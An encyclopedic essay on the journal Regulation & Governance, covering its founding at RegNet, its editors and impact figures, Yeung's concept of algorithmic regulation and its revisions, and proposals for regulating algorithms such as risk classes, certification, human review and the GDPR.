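# The journal Regulation &amp; Governance and its research on algorithms, platforms and AI

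## The journal's founding and editorial direction, 2007–2026

*Regulation & Governance* is a peer-reviewed social science journal that Wiley publishes quarterly. Its first issue came out in 2007, and by October 2026 it had reached the fourth issue of its twentieth volume, according to RePEc's index page *Contact information of John Wiley & Sons*. Its authors study how states, firms and other bodies set rules, how they get people to follow them, and what happens when people don't. Algorithms became one of the journal's subjects when it was about ten years old, and by then its contributors had established ways of thinking about what a regulator is and how one should behave.

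### Regulation, governance and RegNet

In everyday speech, regulation means government rules enforced by inspectors. Social scientists use the word more broadly, but disagree about how much it covers. In the narrowest sense, it means binding rules and a way of checking compliance. A broader sense includes everything state agencies do to steer an economy. The broadest includes every mechanism of social control, even those that nobody intended and no state runs. Most lawyers, economists and political scientists use the first two senses, while scholars of law and society tend to use the third.

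The most useful definition of regulation for the journal's work on algorithms is one of intermediate breadth. It covers any intentional attempt, by a state or by anyone else, to manage risk or change behaviour towards a set goal, such as a speed limit or a supermarket's demand that its growers pass a pesticide audit. It excludes the habit of queuing, since nobody set out to create it.

Governance is a wider term than regulation and covers all the rules, institutions and practices that order social life. One common view is that governance includes providing things, distributing them and steering behaviour, and that regulation is the steering. For example, a public hospital is part of governance when it treats patients, and the inspectorate that checks its wards is regulating it.

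The plan for the journal arose at RegNet (the Regulatory Institutions Network), a research centre that John and Valerie Braithwaite founded at the Australian National University in Canberra. The centre is now formally the School of Regulation and Global Governance, and it says it has influenced academic debate for more than twenty years (RegNet 2025). Its researchers take a broad view of who regulates, and RegNet (2021) counted private organisations, religious institutions and customary leaders as regulators alongside government agencies. The 43 chapters of Drahos's *Regulatory theory* (2017), a collection from the centre, cover subjects as varied as tax havens, spam, wildlife crime, traditional medicine in the Cook Islands and patients who regulate their own health care.

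The best-known theory from this circle is responsive regulation, which John Braithwaite and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres set out in a 1992 book. They argued that inspectors should not rely only on punishment or only on persuasion. Punishing every breach leads well-meaning firms to resent the regulator and hide things, while persuasion alone lets ill-intentioned firms carry on as before. They proposed that regulators respond to how a firm behaves, starting with talk, moving to warnings and then penalties if talk fails, and returning to milder measures once the firm puts things right.

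They drew the options as a pyramid, broad at the base because most cases should end there. The penalty at the tip matters even if the regulator rarely uses it, because a firm that knows it could lose its licence has a reason to listen to advice.

Colin Scott wrote about responsive enforcement in *The regulatory state and beyond*, a chapter of the RegNet collection, and drew the enforcement pyramid for Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007. If a shop charges more at the till than it advertises, an official can explain the rule and ask the owner to correct the labels. If the labels stay wrong, the agency can seek a written undertaking, then serve a compliance notice, and finally prosecute. Scott argues more broadly that Braithwaite's work makes the state central to regulation and also shows the limits of its role.

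### The founding

Braithwaite (2016) described the journal's founding in *David Levi-Faur and Regulation & Governance*. David Levi-Faur, a political scientist, was a research fellow at RegNet when he brought Braithwaite the plan. Braithwaite was reluctant "because it seemed so much work", but Levi-Faur promised to do most of it and, by Braithwaite's account, did. They persuaded Blackwell, a publisher that is now part of Wiley, to run the journal from its Melbourne office. Cary Coglianese, then at Harvard's Kennedy School and later at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, joined as the third editor. Braithwaite credits him with connecting the Australian-run journal to North American networks, work that later co-editors from the United States and Canada continued.

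Levi-Faur, Braithwaite and Coglianese seem to have founded the journal together, though some reference entries name only Levi-Faur. Braithwaite credits Levi-Faur with the idea and most of the labour, but he writes "we" of the dealings with Blackwell and describes Coglianese as an editor in his own right. His account is also a tribute to a friend, so it may understate his own part. An independent notice from the time, Klein's (2006) *New Journal*, a post on an economics blog, announced the journal in September 2006 with all three men as editors. The editorial board Klein described included the law professors Susan Rose-Ackerman and Cass Sunstein, the economist Kip Viscusi and the political scientist Margaret Levi.

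Levi-Faur also had an intellectual stake in the journal. Braithwaite credits him and Jacint Jordana with the idea that we live in an era of "regulatory capitalism", in which the spread of markets brings more rules and more rule-makers. Someone who holds that view would want a journal where people who study rules in banking, policing and food safety read one another's work.

### Editors and scope

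The three founders, Coglianese, Braithwaite and Levi-Faur, were still writing together in December 2008, when they published *Change and Challenge in Regulation and Governance*. Of the three, only Levi-Faur appears as an editor in two later sources. WordDisk's *Regulation & Governance*, an encyclopedia entry from about 2021, lists him with two California-based scholars, Jodi Short and Benjamin Van Rooij. *Resources in the field of regulation and governance*, an undated list from the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR), lists him with Sally Simpson and Eva Thomann. All five signed the journal's anniversary editorial in November 2021, so one pair probably replaced the other around then.

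The current editors-in-chief, according to Wikiwand's *Regulation & Governance*, are Graeme Auld of Carleton University in Canada, Ning Liu of the City University of Hong Kong, Alketa Peci of the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil and Yves Steinebach of the University of Oslo. Auld started on 1 February 2025, according to Carleton University's *SPPA's Graeme Auld New Co-Editor Of Regulation & Governance* (2025), which describes his field as environmental and private regulatory governance. None of the three founders is among the current editors, although former editors sit on an executive board. The editors now work on four continents, whereas earlier co-editors came largely from North America and Europe.

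The journal's stated scope has hardly changed. The description on the ECPR list repeats, almost word for word, the one Klein posted in 2006, which presented the journal as a platform for political scientists, lawyers, sociologists, historians, criminologists, psychologists, anthropologists and economists. The October 2026 issue broadly fits that description and includes an article by Carole Gibbs and colleagues on bringing criminology back into the study of regulation. The range of topics has changed, and the journal's keywords now include algorithmic regulation, emerging technologies and "regtech", which is software that helps firms comply with rules or agencies supervise them.

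### Impact figures and Braithwaite's objection

According to Wikiwand, Regulation & Governance published 71 articles in 2024, accepted 12 per cent of submissions and received 360,000 full-text views.

Comparisons of the journal with others usually rely on the impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's articles from the previous two years receive in a given year. Braithwaite relayed the 2015 figures from a message by Levi-Faur, and WordDisk lists those for 2020.

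| | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact factor | 2.724 | 5.400 |
| Rank in public administration | 3rd of 47 | 4th of 48 |
| Rank in political science | 8th of 163 | 13th of 183 |
| Rank in law | 10th of 147 | 3rd of 151 |

The journal's impact factor nearly doubled in five years, but the journal slipped in two of the three rankings. Much of the rise must therefore reflect a general increase in citations across journals, and the journal clearly gained on its peers only in law. A single year's impact factor shows little about the journal's standing without its rank. By 2023 the impact factor had fallen back to 3.5.

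Braithwaite also had a more basic objection to citation scores. They "measure Northern impact orthodoxies", he wrote, meaning that they record what scholars in rich countries find worth citing and miss what matters in the global South. Southern journals can spread good ideas without earning high scores. He still treated high citation as one sign of success, but he refused to treat low citation as a sign of failure. He also reported that Patrick Dunleavy of the London School of Economics preferred Google Scholar's five-year h score. The journal's was 25, meaning that 25 of its articles from the previous five years had at least 25 citations each, and this put it around sixth in Google's list for public policy and administration.

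### Has the journal made a difference?

The founders set a different test from the start, opening the first issue with a seven-page editorial titled *Can regulation and governance make a difference?* (Braithwaite, Coglianese and Levi-Faur, 2007). The launch text that Klein posted earlier had described the journal's aims. Research on regulation had been scattered across disciplines, and the editors wanted those disciplines to argue with one another, produce new theory and evidence, and give practitioners something they could use. Only the last of these aims was directed at people outside the university.

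In *Editors' Introduction* to the anniversary supplement, Short, Levi-Faur and colleagues (2021) ask whether the journal has made a difference. Writing in dialogue with the founders, they look back at the original vision and ahead to the next fifteen years. Their tone is much darker than that of the launch text. They list the pandemic, systemic racism, inequality, authoritarianism and the climate emergency as strains on regulation, and add that regulation has itself become a target of political backlash, over everything from mask requirements to low-carbon fuel policies. They conclude that the founding vision is more relevant than ever, and ask again what difference regulation and governance can make.

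This argument conflates whether regulation is indispensable in a crisis with whether a journal about regulation has helped anyone. Regulation could be indispensable even if the journal had helped no one. Short and colleagues also chose not to cite individual works, to keep their picture of the field inclusive, so readers cannot trace any accomplishment to an article and check it. Strikingly, their list of crises includes no technology.

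In the same supplement, Jeroen van der Heijden's *Why meta-research matters to regulation and governance scholarship* (2021) argued that the field should do more meta-research, a systematic and repeatable way of combining findings across many original studies. He demonstrated it by synthesizing the empirical research on responsive regulation. The synthesis built on *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), his review for a Victoria University of Wellington series on regulatory practice. He had also described the method in *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a post on his blog, Regulatory Frontlines. He began with more than 1,000 journal articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book and narrowed them to 30 to assess whether the theory works.

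Van der Heijden found that the theory is widely used across many countries and policy areas. It gives regulators many rules of thumb and practical strategies well beyond the pyramid. The 2021 article ends with five lessons from the empirical literature and an agenda for further syntheses. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the book helped him judge whether the theory works, which is little evidence for an idea with so much influence on inspectors. Because he started from articles that cited the book, he would also have missed any study that measured what happens when an agency escalates from warnings to fines but did not cite it.

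Five years earlier Martin Lodge, who directed the London School of Economics' research centre on risk and regulation, had raised doubts about the field as a whole. His *Regulation scholarship in crisis?* (Lodge 2016) introduced a set of short papers from a workshop at the centre. He began with the field's signs of success: handbooks, degree programmes, a conference and a dedicated journal, *Regulation & Governance*. He then asked how useful the field had been when regulated industries failed, as in the 2008 financial crisis, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Europe's horsemeat scandal. He wanted to know whether the literature had pointed to the kinds of weakness that investigators later found, and whether its theories helped explain the aftermath. He did not blame scholars for failing to predict these events.

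"Capture", the idea that an industry comes to control its own regulator, is a common theory in the field, but Lodge cited work showing that the evidence for it is often weak. He thought responsive enforcement had taught researchers and officials a good deal, but that its critics had a point in saying it underrates politics and the limits on what an agency in a given country can do. In the Irish example, if the agency could not afford a court case, it could not use the top of the enforcement pyramid, and a shopkeeper who knew this could ignore the early steps. Lodge also noted that austerity after 2008 may have weakened enforcement, especially at the local level.

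Some of Lodge's doubts concern the scholars more than their theories. The criminologist Steve Tombs had accused the field, and Lodge's centre by name, of an uncritical orthodoxy that left out power and class. Lodge dismissed this as punditry but conceded that it deserved some reflection, because a few dominant models can go unchallenged when challenging them might damage a career. He shared Braithwaite's concern about a bias towards the global North. He also cited a 2014 article in which Braithwaite judged that regulatory scholarship had failed to displace the old disciplinary silos. Braithwaite was one of the journal's founders, and he made this judgment seven years after it launched with a stated aim of encouraging discussion between disciplines.

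Overall, Lodge thought the field was flourishing, with better methods and a useful position on the borders of several disciplines, where new ideas tend to start. But he worried that scholars would focus on advanced measurement and on publishing in their home disciplines' top journals, neglect theory, and end up as well-informed commentators on the latest regulatory fashion.

Lodge also included technology in his list of pressures. He observed that regulators have struggled to fit new machines into old categories since the railways, but that big data and algorithms that both detect and shape people's preferences might change the field's own questions and methods. Karen Yeung contributed a paper on algorithmic regulation to the same collection, and her later article on the subject in *Regulation & Governance* is fourth on the list for the journal in CitEc, a citation index.

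## Regulation by algorithms: Yeung's concept and its revisions, 2017–2022

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, published the article *Algorithmic regulation: A critical interrogation* online in July 2017 and in print in December 2018. She treated software that monitors people and steers their behaviour as a form of regulation, and analysed it with concepts that the journal's readers already used to study inspectorates and licensing boards.

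### The definition and the eight forms

Yeung defines an algorithm as an encoded procedure that turns input data into a desired output. She defines algorithmic regulation as a decision-making system that manages risk or changes behaviour in some area of activity by continually producing knowledge from data. The version she and Martin Lodge gave in a 2019 book, which Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2021) quotes, specifies that the data come directly from the regulated environment, in real time. The system uses this knowledge to refine its own operations, or to prompt someone to refine them, to meet a preset goal. For example, a city would be using algorithmic regulation if it read sensors under its roads and retimed its traffic lights every few minutes to shorten queues, but not if it ran the lights on a printed timetable that an engineer had drawn up on a computer.

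Yeung built on the work of the legal scholar Julia Black. In *Algorithmic regulation*, the introduction to a special issue on the concept, Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) explain that Black saw regulation as a control loop with three functions. Like a thermostat, a regulator sets a standard, gathers information about whether behaviour meets it, and intervenes when it doesn't.

Yeung identified two possible designs for each of the three functions, which combine to make eight forms (2 × 2 × 2). The standard can be fixed or adaptive. Monitoring can react to what people have done or predict what they are likely to do. The system can carry out a sanction itself or recommend one to a human. In speed enforcement, for example, a road authority can post a permanent limit or let software adjust it to the traffic. Cameras can record drivers who break the limit, or a model can pick out drivers who probably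 will. The system can then send a fine automatically or pass the case to an officer. In all eight forms, the purpose is fixed. Software may change the speed limit throughout the day to serve a goal that someone chose beforehand, such as keeping traffic moving.

The most troubling forms combine prediction with automatic enforcement, because they can penalise people for things they haven't done, with no one reviewing the case. Yeung drew her doubts about legitimacy from studies of regulation, legal critiques, surveillance studies and critical data studies, a field that examines how organisations make and use data. Gritsenko and Wood (2022), in *Algorithmic governance*, cite her for the point that turning rules into software is never purely technical, because the design contains values that may stay hidden. For example, choosing how far over the limit a driver must go before a speed camera is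 triggered is a policy decision, though it may look like a calibration setting.

In a separate article, Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for a prompt or default that software keeps adjusting to each person's data. A single hypernudge can affect millions of people at once. People whose options an algorithm has arranged may not know that anyone is steering them, whereas a driver can see a speed hump and complain to the council about it.

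Lodge and Andrea Mennicken asked whether algorithmic regulation was new. Their paper appeared in Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues' *Algorithmic Regulation* (2017), a set of papers from a London workshop held the month Yeung's article went online. They thought greater storage and processing power merely extended older systems of control. They saw a real difference in software that updates itself in ways outsiders can't follow, and in its reliance on observation and default settings, to which users casually consent. They also warned that no algorithm is unbiased, since its starting settings and the available data both matter, and concluded that algorithms used to regulate need to be regulated themselves.

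### From article to special issue

At a four-day retreat hosted by the Volkswagen Foundation, Yeung and Lena Ulbricht, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, discovered that they were working on similar questions. They organised conference panels, invited participants from several disciplines, and then put out a wider call for articles.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Yeung submits her article |
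| July 2017 | The journal publishes it online |
| October 2017 | Yeung and Ulbricht discuss the concept at the retreat |
| July 2018 | They hold panels at a regulatory governance conference in Lausanne |
| December 2018 | Yeung's article appears in print |
| August 2021 | The journal accepts their introduction to the special issue and publishes it online |
| January 2022 | The special issue appears in print |

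Yeung's article took almost a year to reach readers, and the printed response came out nearly five and a half years after she submitted the article. That is slow for this subject, although the journal put articles online well before the printed issue. For example, a library catalogue dates Bellanova and de Goede's *The algorithmic regulation of security* (2020) to July 2020, eighteen months before it appeared in print.

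Ulbricht and Yeung recall that in 2016 many people thought voluntary self-regulation by technology companies gave enough protection. By the time the special issue went to press, the European Union had proposed its AI Act, and governments had adopted Covid-19 apps that did far less to limit infection than their promoters expected. The contributors had written their articles before some of these events. The delay in publication mattered less for a general concept than it would have for advice on a particular bill.

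RePEc lists twelve articles in the special issue, including the introduction. About half deal with how to control algorithms, and the others test or extend Yeung's concept. In the introduction, Ulbricht and Yeung loosen her definition. They describe algorithmic regulation as sustained, intentional attempts to use algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk, without mentioning real-time data or systems that refine themselves. The definition therefore also covers many simpler systems, including an ordinary speed camera that issues fines.

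### The Uber app as a regulator

In *Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation* (2020), Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht applied the concept to Uber's driver app. Uber is the regulator in this case, not the company that politicians were trying to regulate, as it was in New York. They renamed the three functions, calling information-gathering "representation", standard-setting "direction" and behaviour modification "intervention". The term "representation" adds the point that designers have to choose which features of a driver's work to measure, and how to turn them into data, before the app can gather any information. Depending on those choices, a driver who waits while an elderly passenger finds her keys may appear in the data only as slow.

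The app represents drivers partly through a score that combines customers' ratings. It directs them by allocating rides. According to *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design*, when a customer requests a trip, the app picks the closest driver, who cannot choose the passenger or destination and learns almost nothing about the customer before accepting. The app intervenes through rewards, through screen design and, as a last resort, by shutting drivers out of the platform.

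Uber publicly stresses its drivers' autonomy, but according to Ulbricht and Yeung, Eyert and colleagues found that drivers can hardly ever break the app's rules, because it measures compliance closely and the threat of exclusion is constant. This leaves little room for professional discretion or the small acts of resistance found in most workplaces. It also makes it harder for drivers to develop trust, identify with the company or organise among themselves. The Weizenbaum Institute, Eyert and colleagues' own institute, put it more mildly in *Control and coordination through algorithms* (2020). The paper acknowledges that drivers gain some flexibility over when and where they work, but adds that the app shapes the work heavily without giving drivers the rights and benefits that came with older forms of employment.

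These accounts are compatible, because drivers can choose whether to work on a given evening but have very little control over how the work goes once they have logged on. They seem to value that freedom. *Between protection and flexibility*, an article from 2026, reports that Uber drivers in Johannesburg want regulation to protect them but fear that it would reduce their flexibility. A study of only how closely the app controls each ride would not explain why drivers might hesitate to support a law meant to help them.

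It is less clear how much Yeung's concept added to the analysis. In 2020 Kellogg and colleagues published a rival scheme for studying management by algorithm, which *Algorithmic Management* summarises as direction, evaluation and discipline. That scheme has over 1,000 citations and overlaps considerably with Eyert and colleagues' version of Yeung's concept. The main advantage of Eyert and colleagues' version is that it can also describe a welfare office or a news feed, where the people being regulated are not employees.

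### Security flags and disaster maps

Security agencies, unlike Uber's managers, often don't know in advance what they are looking for. This was Bellanova and de Goede's main difficulty with Yeung's definition. They studied two programmes through which the European Union and the United States share commercial data. One uses passenger name records, which airlines create to manage bookings. These can include a traveller's address, credit card number, seat preferences and history of flight changes, as Nouskalis (2011) explains in *Biometrics, e-Identity, and the Balance between Security and Privacy*. The other, the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, draws on data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment messages.

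Bellanova and de Goede studied how engineers and officials had built the systems that carry these data, looking at how the data are structured, what the architecture permits, and what users see. They read the official joint reports on the finance programme closely. They found that security agencies could get commercial data quickly, without involving a judge or making a new request abroad each time. Formal redress procedures existed, but people could rarely use them to much effect, and in practice privacy protection had mostly narrowed to keeping the data secure.

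*The algorithmic regulation of security* adds "emergent" standard-setting to Yeung's taxonomy. An agency searching bookings for suspicious patterns, for example, may work out what counts as suspicious during the search, whereas a speed limit is set in advance. Emergent standards depart further from fixed ones than Yeung's adaptive standards do, because adaptive standards change to serve a fixed goal.

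The programmes also "flag" people for closer scrutiny. Yeung had distinguished recommendations from automatic sanctions, and Bellanova and de Goede place flags in between. A flag is advice to the officer, who still decides what to do. But the traveller faces a worrying delay whatever the officer decides, and may experience it as a punishment even though nobody intended it as one.

Fleur Johns and Caroline Compton extended the concept to two United Nations platforms that don't recommend anything. Haze Gazer maps smoke haze and CycloMon maps cyclones, both in real time, to help users understand and respond to these hazards. According to Ulbricht and Yeung, Johns and Compton traced the data on these maps to three "data jurisdictions" (the market, public science and humanitarian work), each with its own norms about who may say and do what. Responsibility becomes diffuse when a single platform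 combines data from all three. Companies often volunteer their data to such projects, and Johns and Compton argue that outsiders scrutinise these arrangements less because they are not for profit.

People still decide which data to include and how to display them, and those choices determine what a relief worker sees. A district with few sensors or phones could look calm on the map during a disaster. Ulbricht and Yeung accept this, but they would class the two platforms as algorithmic surveillance, which falls outside the original concept, because the software neither makes nor recommends decisions.

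### Hierarchies, markets, networks and users

Daria Gritsenko and Matthew Wood focused more on how algorithms change older ways of governing than on which systems count as algorithmic regulation. They compared these ways of governing by whether people set the rules in advance or work them out as they go, and by how much time and effort those in charge must keep putting in. Hierarchies set rules in advance and need constant supervision. Networks based on cooperation, which they call co-governance, also take a lot of effort, but their rules emerge from dealings between members. In self-governance, such as a news market policed by its own profession, rules emerge with less effort. Algorithms push all three towards a fourth type, in which a designer sets the rules in advance and then has little to do.

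Gritsenko and Wood illustrated this with one case for each mode of governance. For hierarchy they used speeding, drawing on a 2008 comparison of European countries. When British police officers caught a speeding driver, the case went to court, but when the automated system did, the car's registered keeper received a fixed penalty notice, which reached a court only if someone contested it. For self-governance they used disinformation. Facebook and Twitter used to investigate posts after users reported them, but from about 2015 they increasingly built filters and warnings into their software. For co-governance they used sharing. Someone who once got a lift from a colleague now relies on Uber's matching software and on star ratings from strangers.

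The effects were uneven. Speeding already had rules set in advance, so the main change was that the police had less to do. Companies had never put sustained effort into stopping disinformation, so the main change there was the timing of the rules. Sharing changed in both respects, and Gritsenko and Wood therefore conclude that algorithms transform cooperative networks the most, although people often credit algorithms with making such networks possible. They support this by contrast with Freegle, where people give away unwanted goods, and MamaBake, where they share meals. Both let members deal with one another directly without using algorithms to replace trust, and both have kept most features of co-governance.

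The finding about sharing depends heavily on what Uber replaced. Uber turned a relationship into a transaction if it replaced a favour from a colleague, but the change is much smaller if it replaced a telephone call to a taxi firm, which was already a commercial service. Gritsenko and Wood also chose their cases as illustrations and relied on existing research, so their conclusions are more hypotheses than measurements.

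Noemi Festic instead studied how people respond to such systems, in a qualitative study of users' experience of "algorithmic selection", the automatic ranking of information by its supposed relevance. She compared areas of everyday life (social and political information, recreation, shopping and socialising), whereas most research on platforms covers one application at a time. She examined how often people used applications in each area, how much these mattered to them, whether they knew about the algorithms and the risks, and what they did about risks they noticed.

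Ulbricht and Yeung report Festic's finding that users don't follow recommendations blindly. Few people saw risks, but those who did had ways of coping with them. Awareness was relatively high for information services, and Ulbricht and Yeung suggest that public controversies about Google and Facebook may have raised it. They also note that users saw few real alternatives to these services and felt they had little power to resist them. Scepticism is therefore a weak safeguard, as a person can distrust a search engine's ranking and still pick a result from the first page. Festic's study was qualitative, so it is better evidence of how people cope than of how many do.

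### Whether intention is the right test

Ulbricht and Yeung answered these challenges by calling the concept "valuable and maturing". They conceded that Yeung had offered a "skeleton" that each contributor had to fill out with other theories. They also conceded that she hadn't said what counts as a decision, and that she had largely taken the data for granted without asking where it came from. They think the concept's openness is mostly a strength, because it lets lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists work on the same problem.

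Yeung was assessing her own idea and Ulbricht had co-written the Uber article, so neither is a neutral judge. Their frankness about the concept's faults makes their verdict more credible. But the claim that the concept is "maturing" is hard to test, because if every case that fits it poorly counts as an enrichment, no case can count against it.

Yeung's choice to define regulation by intention is easier to test, and on the whole it holds up. The security programmes are plainly attempts to manage risk, even though officials can't say beforehand exactly what they are looking for. They undermine Yeung's requirement that the goal be fixed in advance, but she could drop that requirement and keep intention. The UN platforms also had a purpose, to help people deal with haze and cyclones. They fall outside her concept because they make no decisions, though a broader account of what a decision is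 might include them.

Intention is a difficult criterion because researchers have to establish it. Uber describes itself as a neutral mediator between drivers and passengers, and researchers who accepted this description would conclude that it regulates nobody. Eyert and colleagues' analysis works because it infers the company's aims from what the app measures and rewards. Focusing on intention also directs attention to the designers' point of view, as Ulbricht and Yeung admit, so the flagged traveller's anxiety is treated as a side effect.

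Festic had taken a broader view in earlier work with Michael Latzer, which Gritsenko and Wood quote as including "intentional and unintentional steering effects" in algorithmic governance. Suppose a video site is designed to keep people watching and also shifts their political views, which nobody planned. Under Yeung's definition, the site regulates their viewing but not their politics, while Latzer and Festic would count both. Their definition is better for finding out what algorithms do to people, but Yeung's is better for deciding whom to hold responsible, because it requires that somebody chose a goal.

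## Regulation of algorithms: proposals and their limits, 2021–2022

Yeung's concept helps to identify who is responsible for an algorithm but leaves open what the law should require of them. *Regulation & Governance* published two groups of articles on that question. The first nine articles in RePEc's listing of the October 2021 issue concern new technologies in general, from cryptocurrencies to gene editing. The January 2022 special issue contains proposals for algorithms in particular, most of which apply a theory that scholars had developed for something else.

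### Emerging technologies and human control

Araz Taeihagh, M Ramesh and Michael Howlett opened the October group with *Assessing the regulatory challenges of emerging disruptive technologies* (2021). Officials usually know less about a new technology than the firms that develop it, and they may have to choose rules before anyone knows how people will use it. Other articles in the group address parts of this difficulty. Jonathan Lewallen used cybersecurity to examine uncertainty over what the problem is, and Stefan Philipsen and colleagues wrote about "legal enclaves" where firms can test new products.

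Mikolaj Firlej and Taeihagh's *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2021) compared American policy on defence and on transport. In defence, people fear that humans will lose control over decisions about life and death, whereas in transport the main attraction is removing the human driver. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguished direct control, which roughly means operating the machine or being able to stop it, from indirect control, which means deciding beforehand how it will work or where it may go. They thought this distinction more useful for writing rules than arguments about what "autonomous" means, and they expected the rules to differ between sectors. A law that merely requires human control therefore leaves out most of what it needs to specify, namely which human must be able to do what, and when.

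### Matching oversight to risk

In *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, Krafft, Zweig and König proposed giving riskier systems more scrutiny. They borrowed the principal–agent model, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. In this model, a principal, such as a client, relies on an agent, such as a lawyer, who may have different interests and knows things the principal doesn't.

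For hiring software, Krafft and colleagues treat the job applicant as the principal in this model, although the usual choice would be the employer, who bought the software. The applicant never asked the software to do anything, but she has legitimate expectations of it, for example that it won't reject her because of her sex. The agent is the software together with the people who commission, design and run it. "Agency loss" is the gap between what the system does and what it would do if it met her expectations.

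The risk depends on how much harm a decision can cause and on the potential for agency loss. That potential grows when people can't switch to another system or judge the results themselves, when the software may learn something unexpected, and when no human rechecks the output. Krafft and colleagues sorted systems into five classes.

| Class | Oversight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing beyond competition | Software that picks clothes for a shopper |
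| 1 | Basic disclosure, and tests of what comes out for a given input | Placement of advertisements in a search engine |
| 2 | Checks that the system pursues acceptable objectives | Software that selects job applicants |
| 3 | A full audit of data and design, with traceable decisions | Detection of breast cancer in scans |
| 4 | No use at all | Possibly lethal autonomous weapons |

A system that recommends clothes needs almost no regulation, because the shopper knows her own taste, can return what she dislikes at little or no cost, and can try a competitor. A job applicant scored by software can't see how it scored other people or ask the employer to use a different product. If the software was trained on years of biased hiring decisions, she may never find out. An inspector would therefore need to examine the training data and the statistical model, and test whether the system meets a set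 standard of fairness.

The most original part of the proposal is that inspectors can check software for particular properties if its designers have prepared it for such tests. They can't do this with a human manager, whose real motives stay hidden. Someone still has to choose the standard, and Krafft and colleagues acknowledge that some mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. In criminal justice, an audit can count how many people a system wrongly labels as likely to reoffend and how many it wrongly labels as safe, but it can't determine which mistake is worse.

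Classifying the systems is also harder than it looks from the table. Krafft and colleagues regard the harm from a hiring tool as unacceptable but not "existentially severe", though someone long out of work might disagree. Regulators also have to estimate the room for agency loss before inspecting the system, when much of the relevant information is still hidden. Krafft and colleagues argue that uncertainty can itself justify stricter oversight. This is sensible, but it would push many unfamiliar systems into the higher classes.

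Ulbricht and Yeung thought the European Union's proposed AI Act sorted risks in a "fairly blunt" way. They found it more proportionate than the European Commission's earlier White Paper, but less nuanced than Krafft and colleagues' scheme. However, firms and officials can apply a short list of risky uses more easily than a judgement about agency loss, so finer sorting isn't always better. Researchers could test this by asking several regulators to classify the same fifty systems independently. If the regulators disagreed widely, most of the extra nuance would be lost in practice.

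### What sustainability labels suggest about certification

Krafft and colleagues noted that a full audit could also support a certificate. Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification systems for machine learning*, considered what such certificates might achieve, drawing on private schemes for sustainable products. Both kinds of certificate cover "credence properties", which a buyer can't check even after using the product, such as whether a coffee grower underpaid the pickers or how a software developer collected the training data. Matus and Veale therefore argued that certifiers of machine learning should build on the structures used for sustainability. Until then, the prominent efforts had centred on networking standards bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

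Sustainability certification is only a mildly encouraging precedent. Its supporters hope for a virtuous cycle in which buyers favour certified goods, more producers join and practice improves. According to Ulbricht and Yeung, the research Matus and Veale drew on shows that this cycle is hard to establish and that no single programme has successfully addressed the full range of sustainability concerns. A coffee label, for example, might cover pesticides but not wages. Matus and Veale concluded that certification could do a limited amount to promote good practice in machine learning. It might serve as one tool among several, or as a step between voluntary initiatives and law.

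Ulbricht and Yeung also stress that private schemes usually lack effective oversight and depend on market forces that often conflict with the public interest. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a British government body, raised a related concern in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). It warned of a race to the bottom in which certifiers approve systems that don't comply, which also damages trust in valid certificates. Its suggested remedies included expelling certifiers that perform badly. But somebody needs the authority to expel them, so a voluntary scheme may need a regulator's backing to stay credible.

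A fair test would compare certified systems with similar uncertified ones and measure both before certification, because careful developers are probably the first to apply. The journal has published work on this question in other industries, including an April 2021 study of how effective voluntary standards were in Honduras's coffee sector.

### Whether a human in the loop delivers justice

Audits and certificates assess a system as a whole, but someone who is refused a loan mostly cares about their own case. A common proposal is to put a human "in the loop" who can review or overrule the software. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns 2022) uses legal philosophy to examine the justification for this. Binns defines individual justice as judging each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Machine learning generalises from earlier cases,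 so Binns argues that only human judgement can serve individual justice in any meaningful way.

The ideal of individual justice conflicts with consistency. Suppose two tenants have missed the same number of rent payments, and a landlord's software gives both the same risk score. One tells a housing officer that she was in hospital, and the officer overrules the score. The other has an equally good reason but meets an officer who never overrules scores. The first tenant has received individual justice, but the landlord has treated similar cases differently. If officers more readily believe people who resemble themselves, their discretion can also lead to discrimination.

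Binns was also concerned that organisations that send only some cases to a human reviewer give individual justice only to the people in those cases. According to Ulbricht and Yeung's summary, he concluded that machines may be able to provide consistency but can't protect individual justice by themselves, and that adding a human doesn't guarantee it either. He wanted people to assess each use of algorithms in its own setting.

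Krafft and colleagues also wanted humans to check some outputs, but for a different reason. They reported that software for reading scans finds more of the true cases than human experts do, but also raises many more false alarms, so experts need to check the positive results. A hospital can measure whether those checks reduce errors, but individual justice is harder to measure. Researchers could record who gets a human review and how often reviewers overrule the software for different groups. This would show whether reviewers give their attention evenly, but not how much inconsistency is acceptable for the sake of treating people as individuals.

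### Is the GDPR built to last?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, already governed many of these systems. It covers almost everyone who processes personal data, except those doing so for purely personal or household purposes. Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, called it an "innovative hybrid" with a good deal of built-in "future-proofing". They drew on research into the tools of government, including the old question of whether lawmakers should write detailed rules or broad principles.

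The GDPR's core principles largely repeat ones from the early 1970s, when computers were mainframes. Organisations must collect data for a stated purpose, take no more than they need and keep it secure. Detailed rules are clearer than such principles, but firms can follow their wording while defeating their purpose. Broad principles are harder to evade this way and aren't tied to a particular technology. They are also vague, which costs small firms a lot in legal advice and favours large companies that can afford to litigate.

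The law also makes organisations do much of the regulating themselves, which is called meta-regulation. They must build data protection into the design of their systems. Before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, they must assess that risk. If it would stay high without countermeasures, they must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the project. Lawmakers therefore don't have to foresee each new technology, because the organisations that want to use it have to examine it.

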